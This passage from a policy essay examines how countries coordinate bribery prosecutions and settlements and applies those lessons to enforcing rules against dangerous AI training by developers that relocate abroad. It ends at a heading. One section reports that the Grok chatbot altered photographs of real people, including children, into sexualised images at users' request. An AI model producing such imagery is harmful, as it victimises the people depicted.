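In November 2006, Munich prosecutors searched Siemens' offices as part of an investigation into secret accounts used for bribes. Siemens had shares listed in New York, so it also reported the matter to the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the SEC. It hired American lawyers to investigate its staff, and they shared their findings with authorities in both countries. The SEC eventually counted at least 4,283 bribes worth about $1.4 billion.

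German and American authorities announced their settlements with Siemens on the same day in December 2008. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* treats this as the start of multijurisdictional resolutions. Siemens paid the United States $800 million ($450 million in criminal fines and $350 million in surrendered profits) and Germany about $856 million, including a fine from the year before. None of this money went to the countries where Siemens had paid the bribes.

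The two governments also shared a monitor, an outsider who checks that a company keeps its promise to reform. The US government accepted Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, for the role.

### Airbus, from first call to settlement

A joint case often starts with a phone call from one prosecutor asking another whether they are looking at the same company. At a December 2025 panel summarised in the Basel Institute on Governance's *Stepping up the fight against foreign bribery*, prosecutors stressed the importance of trust between the people involved. Information from informal contact can guide an investigation, but evidence for a trial usually has to come through mutual legal assistance. The Convention requires its parties to provide that assistance promptly and forbids them to refuse it on grounds of bank secrecy.

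The case against Airbus, the European aircraft maker, began in 2016 after the company told British officials that its applications for export finance had misreported its use of middlemen to sell aircraft. Britain's Serious Fraud Office and the French financial prosecutors each opened an investigation, and in January 2017 they formed a joint investigation team. Members of such a team can share evidence without a formal request for each document. Airbus produced more than 30 million documents, so separate requests would have been impractical. American authorities ran a parallel investigation.

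The prosecutors then had to decide who would charge what. The Convention requires parties with overlapping claims to consult, but it has no rule for choosing between them. Britain handled the bribery in Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ghana, and France handled most of the other countries. The American case covered bribes in China and violations of US arms export rules.

Judges in Paris, London and Washington all approved the settlements on 31 January 2020. Airbus therefore knew the whole bill before it admitted anything.

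| Recipient | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2,083 | 58% |
| Britain | 984 | 27% |
| United States | 531 | 15% |
| Countries where Airbus paid bribes | 0 | 0% |

The American share is small because of credit, where one state subtracts from its own penalty what the company is paying another. DOJ calculated a bribery penalty of about $2.09 billion and subtracted about $1.80 billion for the French payment, which left $294 million. In its agreement with Airbus, DOJ acknowledged that the company was neither an issuer nor a domestic concern, and that France and Britain had stronger claims. About half of the American share was for the arms export violations.

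France's anti-corruption agency monitored Airbus's new compliance programme, and neither Britain nor the United States appointed a second monitor for bribery. Monitors have since become less common in American settlements. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* notes that the DOJ narrowed its use of them in May 2025.

Settlements can also come one after another. Koenig & Bauer Banknote Solutions, a Swiss company that makes security-printing technology, settled with Switzerland in 2017 and with Brazil in October 2026. It agreed to pay Brazil about 69 million reais and now intends to ask Switzerland to refund part of the earlier payment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Credit is harder to arrange when one settlement follows another, because the first state has to return money it has already collected.

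### Thirty-one cases

The OECD's *Sanctioning foreign bribery through multijurisdictional resolutions*, published in 2026, examined 31 coordinated cases from December 2008 to March 2026. Twelve jurisdictions concluded 114 resolutions with at least 74 companies, and all but one of the resolutions avoided a full trial. Fines and confiscation totaled more than $33.7 billion, an average of nearly $1.1 billion per case. In 21 cases the jurisdictions settled at about the same time, and in ten they settled in succession but took account of one another's penalties.

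The United States took part in every case in the sample and accounted for about 58 per cent of the resolutions, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal. Brazil came next with 15 per cent, followed by Britain with 7, Switzerland with 6 and France with 4. These percentages count agreements, not money, and counting this way raises the US share because DOJ and the SEC often sign separate agreements.

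About $12.6 billion, or 37 per cent of the total, went to states whose officials had taken the bribes. The OECD found that every such state that cooperated with the investigation recovered something. Since 2019, at least one such state has taken part in nearly 86 per cent of the cases.

That is a great improvement on Siemens, but the states whose officials took the bribes are not always poor countries cheated by foreign companies. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction group, settled in 2016 over bribes in Brazil and 11 other countries. Brazil, which was both the company's home and the place where much of the bribery happened, was to receive about 80 per cent of the $2.6 billion penalty, with the United States and Switzerland splitting the rest. The other 11 countries had to pursue Odebrecht themselves.

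The OECD's sample also contains only successes. It leaves out cases where prosecutors tried to work together and gave up, or where one state refused to share its evidence.

### What gets in the way

Most countries forbid trying a person twice for the same crime, but many, including the United States, don't count a trial abroad. Charles Finkel, a former executive of a Swiss company's Brazilian subsidiary, was convicted in Brazil in 2019 of bribery-related offences, and an appeal court overturned the convictions in June 2022. American prosecutors filed a sealed complaint against him that October, and he pleaded guilty in New York in 2026 to conspiring to bribe Brazilian officials.

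A company also has no right to credit for what it pays other authorities. Since 2018, DOJ policy has told prosecutors to consider those amounts, but they can decide to subtract nothing from the US penalty.

Inside the EU the rule is much stricter. A final decision in one member state bars a second prosecution for the same acts in another, and a settlement can count as final. A government could abuse this by giving a favoured company a lenient settlement that protects it from prosecution in stricter member states. The EU's top court has limited this risk by refusing to protect a suspect whose case was closed without a detailed investigation. An AI treaty would need a similar exception, or a developer could settle with the most lenient prosecutor to avoid the others.

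Data protection law can delay the transfer of evidence between countries. Under EU law, a company needs a legal basis beyond an American order to send its employees' personal data to the United States. Prosecutors may have to ask the local authorities to collect the material, which can take months.

Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, also differs between countries. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal, the company hired the law firm Jones Day to conduct an internal investigation and deal with the American authorities. Munich prosecutors seized files from the firm's German office, and in 2018 Germany's constitutional court ruled that they could use them. Such cases may lead companies to write less down or to keep their lawyers' notes out of countries where prosecutors could seize them.

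Sharing testimony across borders can also jeopardize a prosecution. British regulators can force a witness to answer questions, while the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In 2017 an American appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Rabobank traders because a key prosecution witness had read testimony that British regulators had forced them to give.

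Some countries also lack the power to settle. A prosecutor who can only go to trial cannot promise a company a date, a sum or an end to the case, so other countries either wait or go ahead alone. France was in roughly this position until 2016. The OECD recommends that every country have at least one workable way to resolve complex corruption cases without a trial.

### Catching people

A settlement with a company does not resolve the cases against its managers, who can flee. BizJet, an American aircraft maintenance company, settled in March 2012 for $11.8 million over bribes in Latin America. In April 2013 DOJ announced charges against four former executives, including Jald Jensen, the sales manager. Two had already pleaded guilty, and a third did so in 2014 after his arrest in Amsterdam.

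Jensen stayed free until May 2026, when Panama's border service, working with Interpol, found and arrested him. Interpol can circulate a wanted notice, but local police decide whether to act on it. Panama handed him over in September, and he pleaded guilty on 30 October, more than 14 years after his employer settled.

Asante Berko, a former investment banker in London, came before an American court by the more usual route of extradition. Prosecutors accused him of arranging bribes to Ghanaian officials so that a Turkish energy company could build a power plant. British police arrested him at Heathrow in 2022, and Britain sent him to the United States in 2024. A New York jury convicted him in August 2026, and in October the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

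Refuge in an unfriendly country can also end. US prosecutors charged Alvaro Pulido, a Colombian, in 2019 and 2021 with laundering money from corrupt Venezuelan contracts. Venezuela detained him in 2023 in its own corruption investigation and had transferred him to US custody by October 2026.

These cases came to court because the charges stayed open until the suspects were caught. An AI executive who moved to a permissive state would likewise risk arrest at every border for years, provided the law made the conduct a crime that the arresting country also recognised. That risk might discourage someone in their thirties from joining Norland, but it would not stop a training run that finishes in months.

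### Grok

The closest thing to an international AI case so far concerns Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. From late December 2025, Grok altered photographs of real people to undress them at users' request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. By late February, at least eight countries were investigating such imagery, according to *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026).

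| Authority | Kind of law | Main steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Platform regulation | Opened an investigation in January, with no outcome by early December |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Online safety | Opened an investigation in January |
| British privacy regulator | Data protection | Opened investigations in February |
| Irish privacy regulator | Data protection | Opened an investigation in February |
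| Canadian privacy regulator | Data protection | Widened its investigation of X and opened one into xAI |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's office in February, handed the case to investigating judges in May |
| Oregon and Virginia | State law | Sued SpaceX, now xAI's owner, in November |

The authorities did talk to one another. Ofcom said it was working closely with the British privacy regulator and the European Commission, according to GRC Report's *French & UK Watchdogs Launch Parallel Probes Into Grok*. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, joined the search in Paris. Ireland leads on privacy for the whole EU because X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so at least the privacy work has a coordinator with legal powers.

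Beyond the EU, cooperation was mostly voluntary. In February, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint warning to companies that generate images. The warning created no binding enforcement mechanism, and the authorities' promise to share information was subject to each country's laws. The United States has no federal privacy regulator that could have signed.

No joint investigation involving the main authorities has become public, nor has any agreement on dividing charges or penalties. A year may be too soon to expect either, since the Siemens case took two years and the Airbus case more than three. Regulators also keep much of their cooperation confidential. But the authorities investigating Grok have a harder job than the Airbus prosecutors, who were all applying laws against bribery. A privacy regulator asks whether xAI had a right to use someone's photograph, while the Commission asks whether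 X assessed the risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

The larger obstacle was xAI's home state. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that DOJ had sent a letter refusing to help the French investigation. In the letter, DOJ accused France of trying to regulate a "public square" in violation of the First Amendment (Uren 2026, *Musk Snubs French Authorities*). The Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of any such letter (Sultan and Hummel 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). Musk ignored a summons to a voluntary interview on 20 April. The prosecutors have since asked the judges to place him and his companies under formal investigation, by warrant if necessary (Reuters 2026, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*).

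Sexual images of children are illegal in the United States too, so the lack of a matching American crime does not fully explain the refusal. But the French investigation had begun with suspected manipulation of X's algorithm and also covered Holocaust denial, which American law protects as speech. A request limited to the images of children would have been harder to refuse, though it might still have failed, given the letter's hostility to the whole case.

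France also tried to find common ground with the United States by raising possible market manipulation, which the United States does prosecute. Fortune (2026) reported that French prosecutors suspected someone had stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock market listing, and that they alerted the American authorities.

In September DOJ went further and applied to support X in an EU court against a €120 million fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The fine came from an older case over X's blue checkmarks and other matters, not Grok. Meanwhile, Oregon and Virginia have gone after the same images that interest the French. State attorneys general can talk to foreign regulators, but formal requests for criminal evidence go through DOJ, which rejected the French requests.

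### Splitting a penalty three ways

Now suppose the home state does want to enforce its rules. Norland keeps its headquarters there but trains a model in a data centre in a second country, the compute host. It skips a required safety test and lies about it, which lets it release the model early and earn an extra $200 million. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in a third country, causing $300 million of damage.

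If each country acted alone, confiscated the same $200 million and added a $400 million fine, Norland would owe $1.8 billion plus compensation for the damage. It would have good reason to fight in all three courts. If the three instead agreed to confiscate the gain once and impose one $400 million fine, Norland would owe $900 million, including $300 million for the hospitals.

The hospitals are paid first, and then each government recovers its investigation costs. The governments can bargain over the remaining $540 million. In this example, the home state gets half for proving the lie, the host state gets 30 per cent for supplying the data centre's records, and the harmed state gets 20 per cent on top of its compensation.

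| $ million | Home state | Compute host | Harmed state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Investigation costs | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Share of the rest | 270 | 162 | 108 | 540 |
| Total | 290 | 192 | 418 | 900 |

Under current American AI laws, countries that cooperated on a case would have almost no fine money to divide. California's maximum fine might not even cover the cost of translation. The EU's fines are large enough to share, but the Commission sets aside no part of them for foreign governments that help, and no treaty requires it to.

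### Why would the host help?

A government whose officials took bribes can present itself as a victim because it overpaid for a power plant, and it gets some of the money back by cooperating. A compute host has less reason to cooperate. It has lost nothing and has been earning money from Norland, and it may lose a good customer if it cooperates.

Suppose Norland's rent, electricity and taxes bring the host country $150 million a year. If the data centre then stands empty for five years, the host loses $750 million and gets $192 million, so it does better by obstructing the investigation. If a new tenant moves in after six months, the host loses only $75 million and comes out ahead by $117 million. Finding a new tenant may therefore do more to secure the host's cooperation than raising its share of the fine. The home state could help by encouraging its law-abiding developers to rent the space,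 which should be easy while computing power is scarce.

The states that control the chip supply could make quicker licences depend on cooperation in past cases as well as on good peer reviews. The data centre's operator might respond to a different incentive, such as protection from prosecution if it hands over its records before anyone asks.

A host that is paid part of the penalty could profit by ignoring a violation for years and then claiming its share. Its share should therefore depend on how quickly it acts. It would have to preserve the training records and model files within a day or two of another state's alert, long before anyone discusses a settlement. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already staff contact points around the clock, through which one member can ask another to preserve electronic evidence for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a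 formal request. But that system serves criminal investigations, so states could not count on it for AI rules that carry only civil penalties.

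## When the leading enforcer steps back or other states resist

The United States took part in all 31 coordinated bribery cases the OECD studied, and most of the deals depended on it. In February 2025 President Trump told American prosecutors to stop opening new cases.

### The pause

Trump's order of 10 February, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), barred new FCPA investigations and prosecutions for 180 days unless the Attorney General made an exception. It also required her to review every open case. Trump had called the FCPA a "horrible law" in a 2012 interview, yet prosecutors brought more cases in his first term than in the terms before and after it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). The order did not bind the SEC, but a senior enforcement official there said the agency would follow the Justice Department's lead.

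The pause ended two months early, on 9 June, when the department issued new guidelines. Prosecutors now weigh four factors, none of which decides a case on its own: whether the bribe helped a drug cartel or similar group, whether it took business from identifiable American competitors, whether it threatened national security, and whether there are strong signs that particular people acted with corrupt intent.

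| Period | DOJ and SEC actions per year |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 31.5 |
| 2017–2020 | 41 |
| 2021–2024 | 24 |
| 2025 | 8, none by the SEC |

These figures come from Gibson Dunn. Other counts differ because there is no agreed way to count related charges or cases that end without prosecution. WilmerHale found seven Justice Department actions in 2025 plus one declination, the lowest total since the firm began counting in 2010. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) gives an average of 36 actions a year for the previous decade. On any of these counts, enforcement fell by more than four lost months can explain.

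Only two companies, TIGO Guatemala and Liberty Mutual, resolved cases with the department in 2025. Liberty Mutual gave up $4.7 million in profits. Prosecutors also indicted the parent of Smartmatic, a voting machine company, over alleged bribes in the Philippines, the first FCPA indictment of a company in 15 years. The company says the government is punishing it for defending its conduct in the 2020 US election and for suing the president's allies. Prosecutors reply that career staff opened the investigation in 2018 and that charges came only after settlement talks failed. Such suspicions are harder to dispel when a government prosecutes very few companies.

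Johnson (2025), in *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*, reports that the department's FCPA unit also shrank from 32 prosecutors to 15 between January and July 2025. A Paris lawyer said he was told to stop assisting the American side of an active joint investigation, and a lawyer in Milan saw far fewer American extradition requests.

### Enforcement in 2026

Cases continued in 2026, mostly against individuals. In February a Pennsylvania jury convicted a former coal executive, Charles Hunter Hobson, of bribing Egyptian officials. In March the French medical device company Balt avoided charges by reporting itself and giving up $1.2 million. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports a deferred prosecution agreement in July with Scoular, a Nebraska company that supplies farm products. The SEC had brought no new FCPA case by mid-July.

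On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a December 2023 law that punishes foreign officials who demand or accept bribes. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), prosecutors accuse Ada Serrano, formerly Honduras's consul general in Atlanta, of taking cash from a Tennessee company in exchange for appointments at the consulate. The company charged its clients about $300 each to cover the bribe and its own services.

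The new law punishes foreigners who ask American exporters for money, so it suits an administration that thinks the FCPA burdens those exporters. But police arrested Serrano in Atlanta, and she allegedly took the bribes in the United States. Reaching a minister who demands money in his own capital would be much harder, and her case does not show whether the law can do it.

### National interest and Article 5

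Trump argues in his order that the FCPA punishes Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" and that national security depends partly on American companies winning access to critical minerals, deep-water ports and other infrastructure. The White House adds that foreign competitors commonly do what the FCPA forbids.

The argument has some force for a single contract, since an American mining company that refuses to pay a bribe may lose the mine to a Chinese rival that does. But Bonucci and two former chairs of the OECD Working Group pointed out in a letter to the Attorney General that most FCPA defendants over the past decade were foreign. The law was therefore restraining many of the rivals too. Christensen and colleagues also found that American investment in corrupt countries fell no more than that of other OECD members, which counts against the claim that American companies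 were at a special disadvantage. Bonucci and the former chairs warned that weaker enforcement would lead officials to ask American companies for more bribes.

Bonucci and Daniel reply that the order revives the reasoning that prevailed before 1997, and with it the collective action problem that the Convention was meant to solve.

The Convention's drafters expected this temptation. Article 5, the clause at issue in the BAE affair, forbids countries to let national economic interest or the identity of the people or companies involved influence a case. Under the official commentary, prosecutors may choose their cases, provided they do so for professional rather than political reasons.

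One stated aim of the Justice Department's guidelines is to limit "undue burdens on American companies that operate abroad". Bonucci told Johnson that this may breach Article 5. In the department's defence, every prosecutor has to set priorities, and the guidelines say that prosecutors will not single out companies by nationality.

The case against Gautam Adani, an Indian billionaire, is a clearer test. In 2024 prosecutors accused him and others of a scheme to pay Indian officials about $250 million for solar power contracts and to mislead American investors. In May 2026 the department asked a judge to dismiss the charges. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) quotes one of its reasons, that the alleged conduct "did not have any effect on U.S. companies". That reason is hard to reconcile with Article 5, although the department also cited Indian investigations and the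 difficulty of prosecuting foreigners for conduct abroad. Adani's lawyers had mentioned a planned $10 billion investment in the United States during settlement talks. Prosecutors said the investment played no part in their decision, and Adani swore that he knew of no promise made in exchange for the dismissal.

No court can enforce Article 5 against a party. The Working Group publicly criticised Britain for dropping the BAE investigation. Mark Pieth, who chaired the group at the time, thinks the OECD should have responded as directly to the American pause. The United States is the OECD's largest financial contributor. The US Justice Department missed the group's meetings in March 2025 but returned in June.

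The order also uses Article 5's silence on national security more broadly than Britain did, because it treats commercial advantage as part of national security. By that reasoning, a government could excuse almost any bribe that won a port or a mine.

### Can Europe take over?

On 20 March 2025 the British, French and Swiss prosecutors responsible for foreign bribery founded a joint task force. The director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office denied that it was a response to Washington. In their founding statement, the members promised a leaders' group, a second group to propose cooperation on cases, and more sharing of good practice (Serious Fraud Office, *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the director told an interviewer that the members would pool resources when they had the right case.

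According to Bonucci and Daniel, the members concede that the task force gives them no shared jurisdiction, and they still obtain evidence from one another through mutual legal assistance. The task force had produced no joint cases by August 2026.

The three task force countries also start from a low base. *Towards Truly Global Anticorruption Enforcement* (Kozlov 2026) counts 320 American enforcement actions between 1977 and 2023, or 69 per cent of the OECD total. The task force countries together brought 71, and the rest of the OECD about 75. Kozlov must be counting more strictly than Gibson Dunn, which finds 386 American actions in 2013–2024 alone, but counting methods can't explain so wide a gap between the countries.

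European prosecutors are also short of money. Kozlov cites an estimate that one FCPA investigation costs $1.5 million a month. At that price, the extra £9.3 million Britain recently gave the Serious Fraud Office would pay for about eight months of one investigation. The comparison is rough, because cooperating companies pay for much of the work themselves. They do so partly because they fear American penalties, and European prosecutors have less to threaten them with.

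Swiss law, for example, caps the fine on a company at 5 million francs. The oil trader Gunvor received Swiss fines of 4 million francs in 2019 and 4.3 million in 2024 (Pycraft 2026, *Gunvor*). Swiss prosecutors also confiscated profits, which they can do on top of a fine. But Gunvor agreed to pay more than $661 million in the United States in 2024 over bribes in Ecuador.

Britain's main result so far is its May 2026 settlement with the defence supplier Ultra Electronics. The company accepted that it had failed to prevent bribery over three public contracts in Oman and Algeria, one worth up to £200 million. It will pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs under the Serious Fraud Office's first deferred prosecution agreement in about five years.

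Ultra had reported itself in 2018, so the case is weak evidence of whether Britain is replacing American enforcement. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier* adds that prosecutors had withdrawn from earlier negotiations and resumed them only after the company changed owners and leaders. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) welcomes the result but doubts that a penalty of this size will deter large defence companies. The campaign group also notes that another major British bribery investigation had collapsed in February.

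The signs are better elsewhere. France concluded a settlement in late 2025 together with Estonia and Ukraine, without an American lead. In April 2026 the EU adopted a directive that sets common definitions of corruption offences and minimum levels for maximum penalties, and Germany proposed raising its top corporate fine for intentional offences from €10 million to €40 million. Member states have two years to align their laws with the directive, so it is too early to tell whether they will bring more cases.

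Kozlov thinks European prosecutors could help the countries whose officials took the bribes, by passing on bank records and sharing the penalties, and that Europe should not try to imitate the United States. Many of the banks that bribes pass through are in London, Paris and Geneva. The plan depends on the bribed officials' countries having prosecutors who are free to use the evidence.

### Laws against cooperating

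Some states go beyond declining to enforce by passing blocking statutes, which restrict sending evidence abroad. France adopted an early one in 1968 and widened it in 1980. Anyone who sends commercial or technical information abroad as evidence, outside the channels that treaties provide, risks six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American judges could order French companies to produce documents despite the statute. Prosecutions under it in France have been very rare.

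The French law has been more useful for bringing French officials into foreign cases. When a request arrives through official channels, French prosecutors learn that a French company is under investigation and can then open their own case. Sapin II also made the French anti-corruption agency responsible for checking what a company under foreign supervision sends abroad. France therefore had a reason to be involved in the Airbus case and the means to take the lead.

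The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids EU companies to comply with listed foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The FCPA is not on the list. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the statute, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway. Losing access to American banks would have cost it far more than any European penalty.

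China has built a wider set of barriers. Since 2018, people and organisations in China have needed official approval to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators. A 2021 data law requires approval before anyone sends data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Under other rules from 2021, the commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply anyway. Regulations issued in March 2025 under China's law against foreign sanctions allow the government to freeze assets, including intellectual property, and to restrict trade and investment.

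Suppose Norland trained its model in a Shanghai data centre and American investigators asked the operator for the training records. The operator would need the Chinese government's permission to send them. If the operator had no American business, it would obey Chinese law. If it depended on American chips, it would have to decide which government could hurt it more, as Total did.

Any permissive state could pass a similar law to attract developers. An enforcer should therefore collect as much evidence as possible outside the host country, for example from chip suppliers, investors and the foreign parents of cloud companies.

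### China and India

China and India have never joined the Convention. Both belong to the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which also requires them to make foreign bribery a crime. China did so in 2011, but an Indian bill from the same year lapsed. Kozlov calls foreign bribery prosecutions by countries outside the OECD virtually nonexistent, which fits China and India but is too sweeping given Brazil's part in the joint cases.

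China is able to prosecute bribery but has no reason to punish Chinese companies for using bribes to win contracts abroad. Arnold & Porter notes that China's domestic investigations and prosecutions keep rising, and in April 2026 the country's top court and prosecutors lowered the sums at which bribery between private parties becomes a crime.

In June 2026 the US Trade Representative found that Brazil, a party to the Convention, was doing too little to fight corruption, and in July the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Brazilian imports partly for that reason. Tariffs could in principle put pressure on states that no treaty binds. But this one looked to many like ordinary trade policy, because the US government had just cut its own bribery enforcement. A tariff justified by another country's lax AI rules would raise the same suspicion.

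### One state, most of the developers

When American prosecutors stepped back, Britain could still punish Ultra because it was a British company. In AI, most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and American companies design most of the chips. If the United States stopped enforcing a ban on dangerous training, other countries would have few frontier developers of their own to prosecute. The United States would then be the permissive state, so Norland would not need to move.

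A short pause in enforcement would also do more damage with AI than with bribery. A company that paid a bribe in the spring of 2025 can still face charges for it. But a four-month pause may be long enough to train a frontier model, and a prosecution after that would come too late. American policy on AI can change at least as fast as policy on bribery. In June 2026 the government imposed controls on two models and lifted them within three weeks.

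The invented numbers in the table show why the division of enforcement among countries matters. In both rows, four countries investigate independently and together have a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation.

| Each country's chance of catching it | All four active | Largest one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 12%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 40% | 32% |

In practice, enforcers are not independent, because the smaller ones often rely on evidence from the largest. The chance in the first row might therefore fall below 14 per cent.

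### What would survive a government that wants to win

If the American government decided that its developers must beat China's and that safety rules were hindering them, some safeguards would be harder for it to remove than others.

**Private suits** do not depend on prosecutors. American courts have held that the FCPA gives victims no right to sue, but investors can sue over false statements. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras agreed to pay investors $2.95 billion in 2018, more than the $1.78 billion in its settlement with American and Brazilian authorities. Such suits require someone who has lost money, though, and a skipped safety test may cause no financial loss until it is too late to prevent the harm.

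American environmental law offers a better model. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently prosecuting it. A similar clause in an AI law would let citizens sue when the government stopped enforcing. Plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show that the violation harmed them, which state courts do not always require. Congress could also abolish the right to sue. In 2005 it shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

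California has taken a small step toward enforcing anti-bribery law itself. In April 2025 its attorney general warned companies that violating the FCPA could also violate the state's unfair competition law. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, which would be too small to worry a multinational unless it committed thousands of violations. The state AI laws carry larger fines. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress could override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing them.

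A US state can sue a developer with offices in San Francisco without asking the federal government. It has much less power over Norland, because the federal government controls both chip licences and formal requests for evidence from abroad.

Treaty duties are weakest against the most important state, the United States. It would have to give a year's notice to leave the Convention, but it could pause enforcement without leaving. An AI treaty could penalize such a breach, but cutting off access to American chips would not work against the United States. The Netherlands could instead withhold ASML's chip-making machines, but those machines contain light sources made in California, which Washington could withhold in return.

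**Independent enforcers** need something of their own to withhold. The EU could close its market to an American developer's model even if the American government objected. The American government would probably retaliate. In February 2025, Trump directed officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that target American technology companies. The EU may be large enough to withstand such a threat, but a small country that depends on American trade probably is not.

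**Long limitation periods** let a later government prosecute offences that an earlier one ignored. The limit for FCPA bribery is five years, though seeking evidence abroad can extend it by up to three more, according to the law firm Proskauer. A bribe paid in March 2025 could therefore be prosecuted until at least March 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to extend the limit to ten years. Companies seem to take the risk seriously, since defence lawyers kept advising them to maintain their compliance programmes during the pause.

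The best way to hold US-based developers accountable is probably a state law that lets citizens sue and has a long limitation period. A president could not suspend it by executive order, and a company would risk facing a less friendly government before the period ran out. The EU's power over its market would add a check on models that developers want to sell there. Neither would reliably stop an American developer from secretly training a dangerous model for its own use with federal approval, because states and citizens would have to learn of the work first, and the federal government could classify it.

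## Four relocations worked through

How much a home state can do about dangerous AI training abroad depends on who has moved and what they left behind. An American company that only rents servers overseas is still under American jurisdiction for most legal purposes, while a Chinese developer using Chinese chips may have no ties to the United States.

To compare such cases, assume that Congress has made it a crime to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence, which developers can get only by passing safety tests. Assume also that the ban covers American companies and citizens wherever they train, and that the government wants to enforce it.

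It would have to be quick, because 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. That assumes they run at 40 per cent of their top speed, a common rate for large training runs. The H100, released in 2022, is the usual unit for measuring AI computing power.

### Training abroad on American servers

Norland keeps its headquarters in San Francisco and rents 100,000 chips in a permissive state from an American cloud company. Its nationality is enough to bring it under the ban, whereas a ban limited to American soil would not have covered it.

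Norland might give the training run to a foreign subsidiary staffed by foreigners. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, and a training ban could do the same. Without such a rule, prosecutors would have to prove that somebody in San Francisco ordered or approved the run.

The cloud company is the most likely to notice the run, but a monthly report on heavy use could reach the government after the run had finished. The contract comes much earlier. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres, says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts. A law requiring cloud companies to ask for the licence before signing would therefore give the government more time than one requiring them to report heavy use.

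Prosecutors would need little from the host country. Norland's code, budgets and messages are in San Francisco or on servers that American companies run, and a US warrant covers them wherever they are stored. The host country might forbid the operator to hand over the data centre's logs, but the case could probably succeed without them. Norland's executives live in California, where the police can arrest them.

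The host could also order the cloud company to keep serving Norland, but the company has far more to lose in the United States. Norland would have trouble replacing it. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators by country and found that 26 countries had only American ones, eight had only Chinese ones and five had both. A local operator could take over, but few have 100,000 spare chips.

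The government could therefore stop this run before it finished, if it learned of the contract. If Norland told the cloud company it wanted the chips to serve customers, the truth might come out only when the usage records looked wrong, and by then much of the training could be over.

### The whole company tries to leave

Now suppose Norland wants to escape American law altogether and take its staff, chips and model files with it. Redwood Research argues that the president could stop a frontier developer from doing this and probably would.

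Under export controls, shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps it, so Norland would need permission to move its own hardware. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress.

Emergency economic powers cover most of what remains. Once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can block any transaction in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Norland would need a foreign landlord, a foreign bank and foreign suppliers, so an order blocking those transactions could stop the move even if it left every chip behind. People who defied the order could go to prison.

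Norland could hardly leave in secret, since hundreds of employees would have to know. Chip smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer uses far more. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100s, and moving that many would take 340 shipments of 5,000 chips. Because OpenAI rents most of its chips, the cloud companies that own them would also have to take part in the crime.

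If Norland abandoned its chips and tried to buy new ones abroad, the government could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any chipmaker that supplied it. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, is not much of an alternative for now. In September it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Norland would also lose its American investors and access to almost every major bank.

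The last premise is that the US government has the political will to block a move. Redwood Research likens the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and members of both parties have supported limits on chip sales. According to the essay, the government would probably block a move to an allied country too, since the United States has pressed allies before over bank secrecy, chip exports and sanctions on Iran.

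#### What could go wrong with the argument

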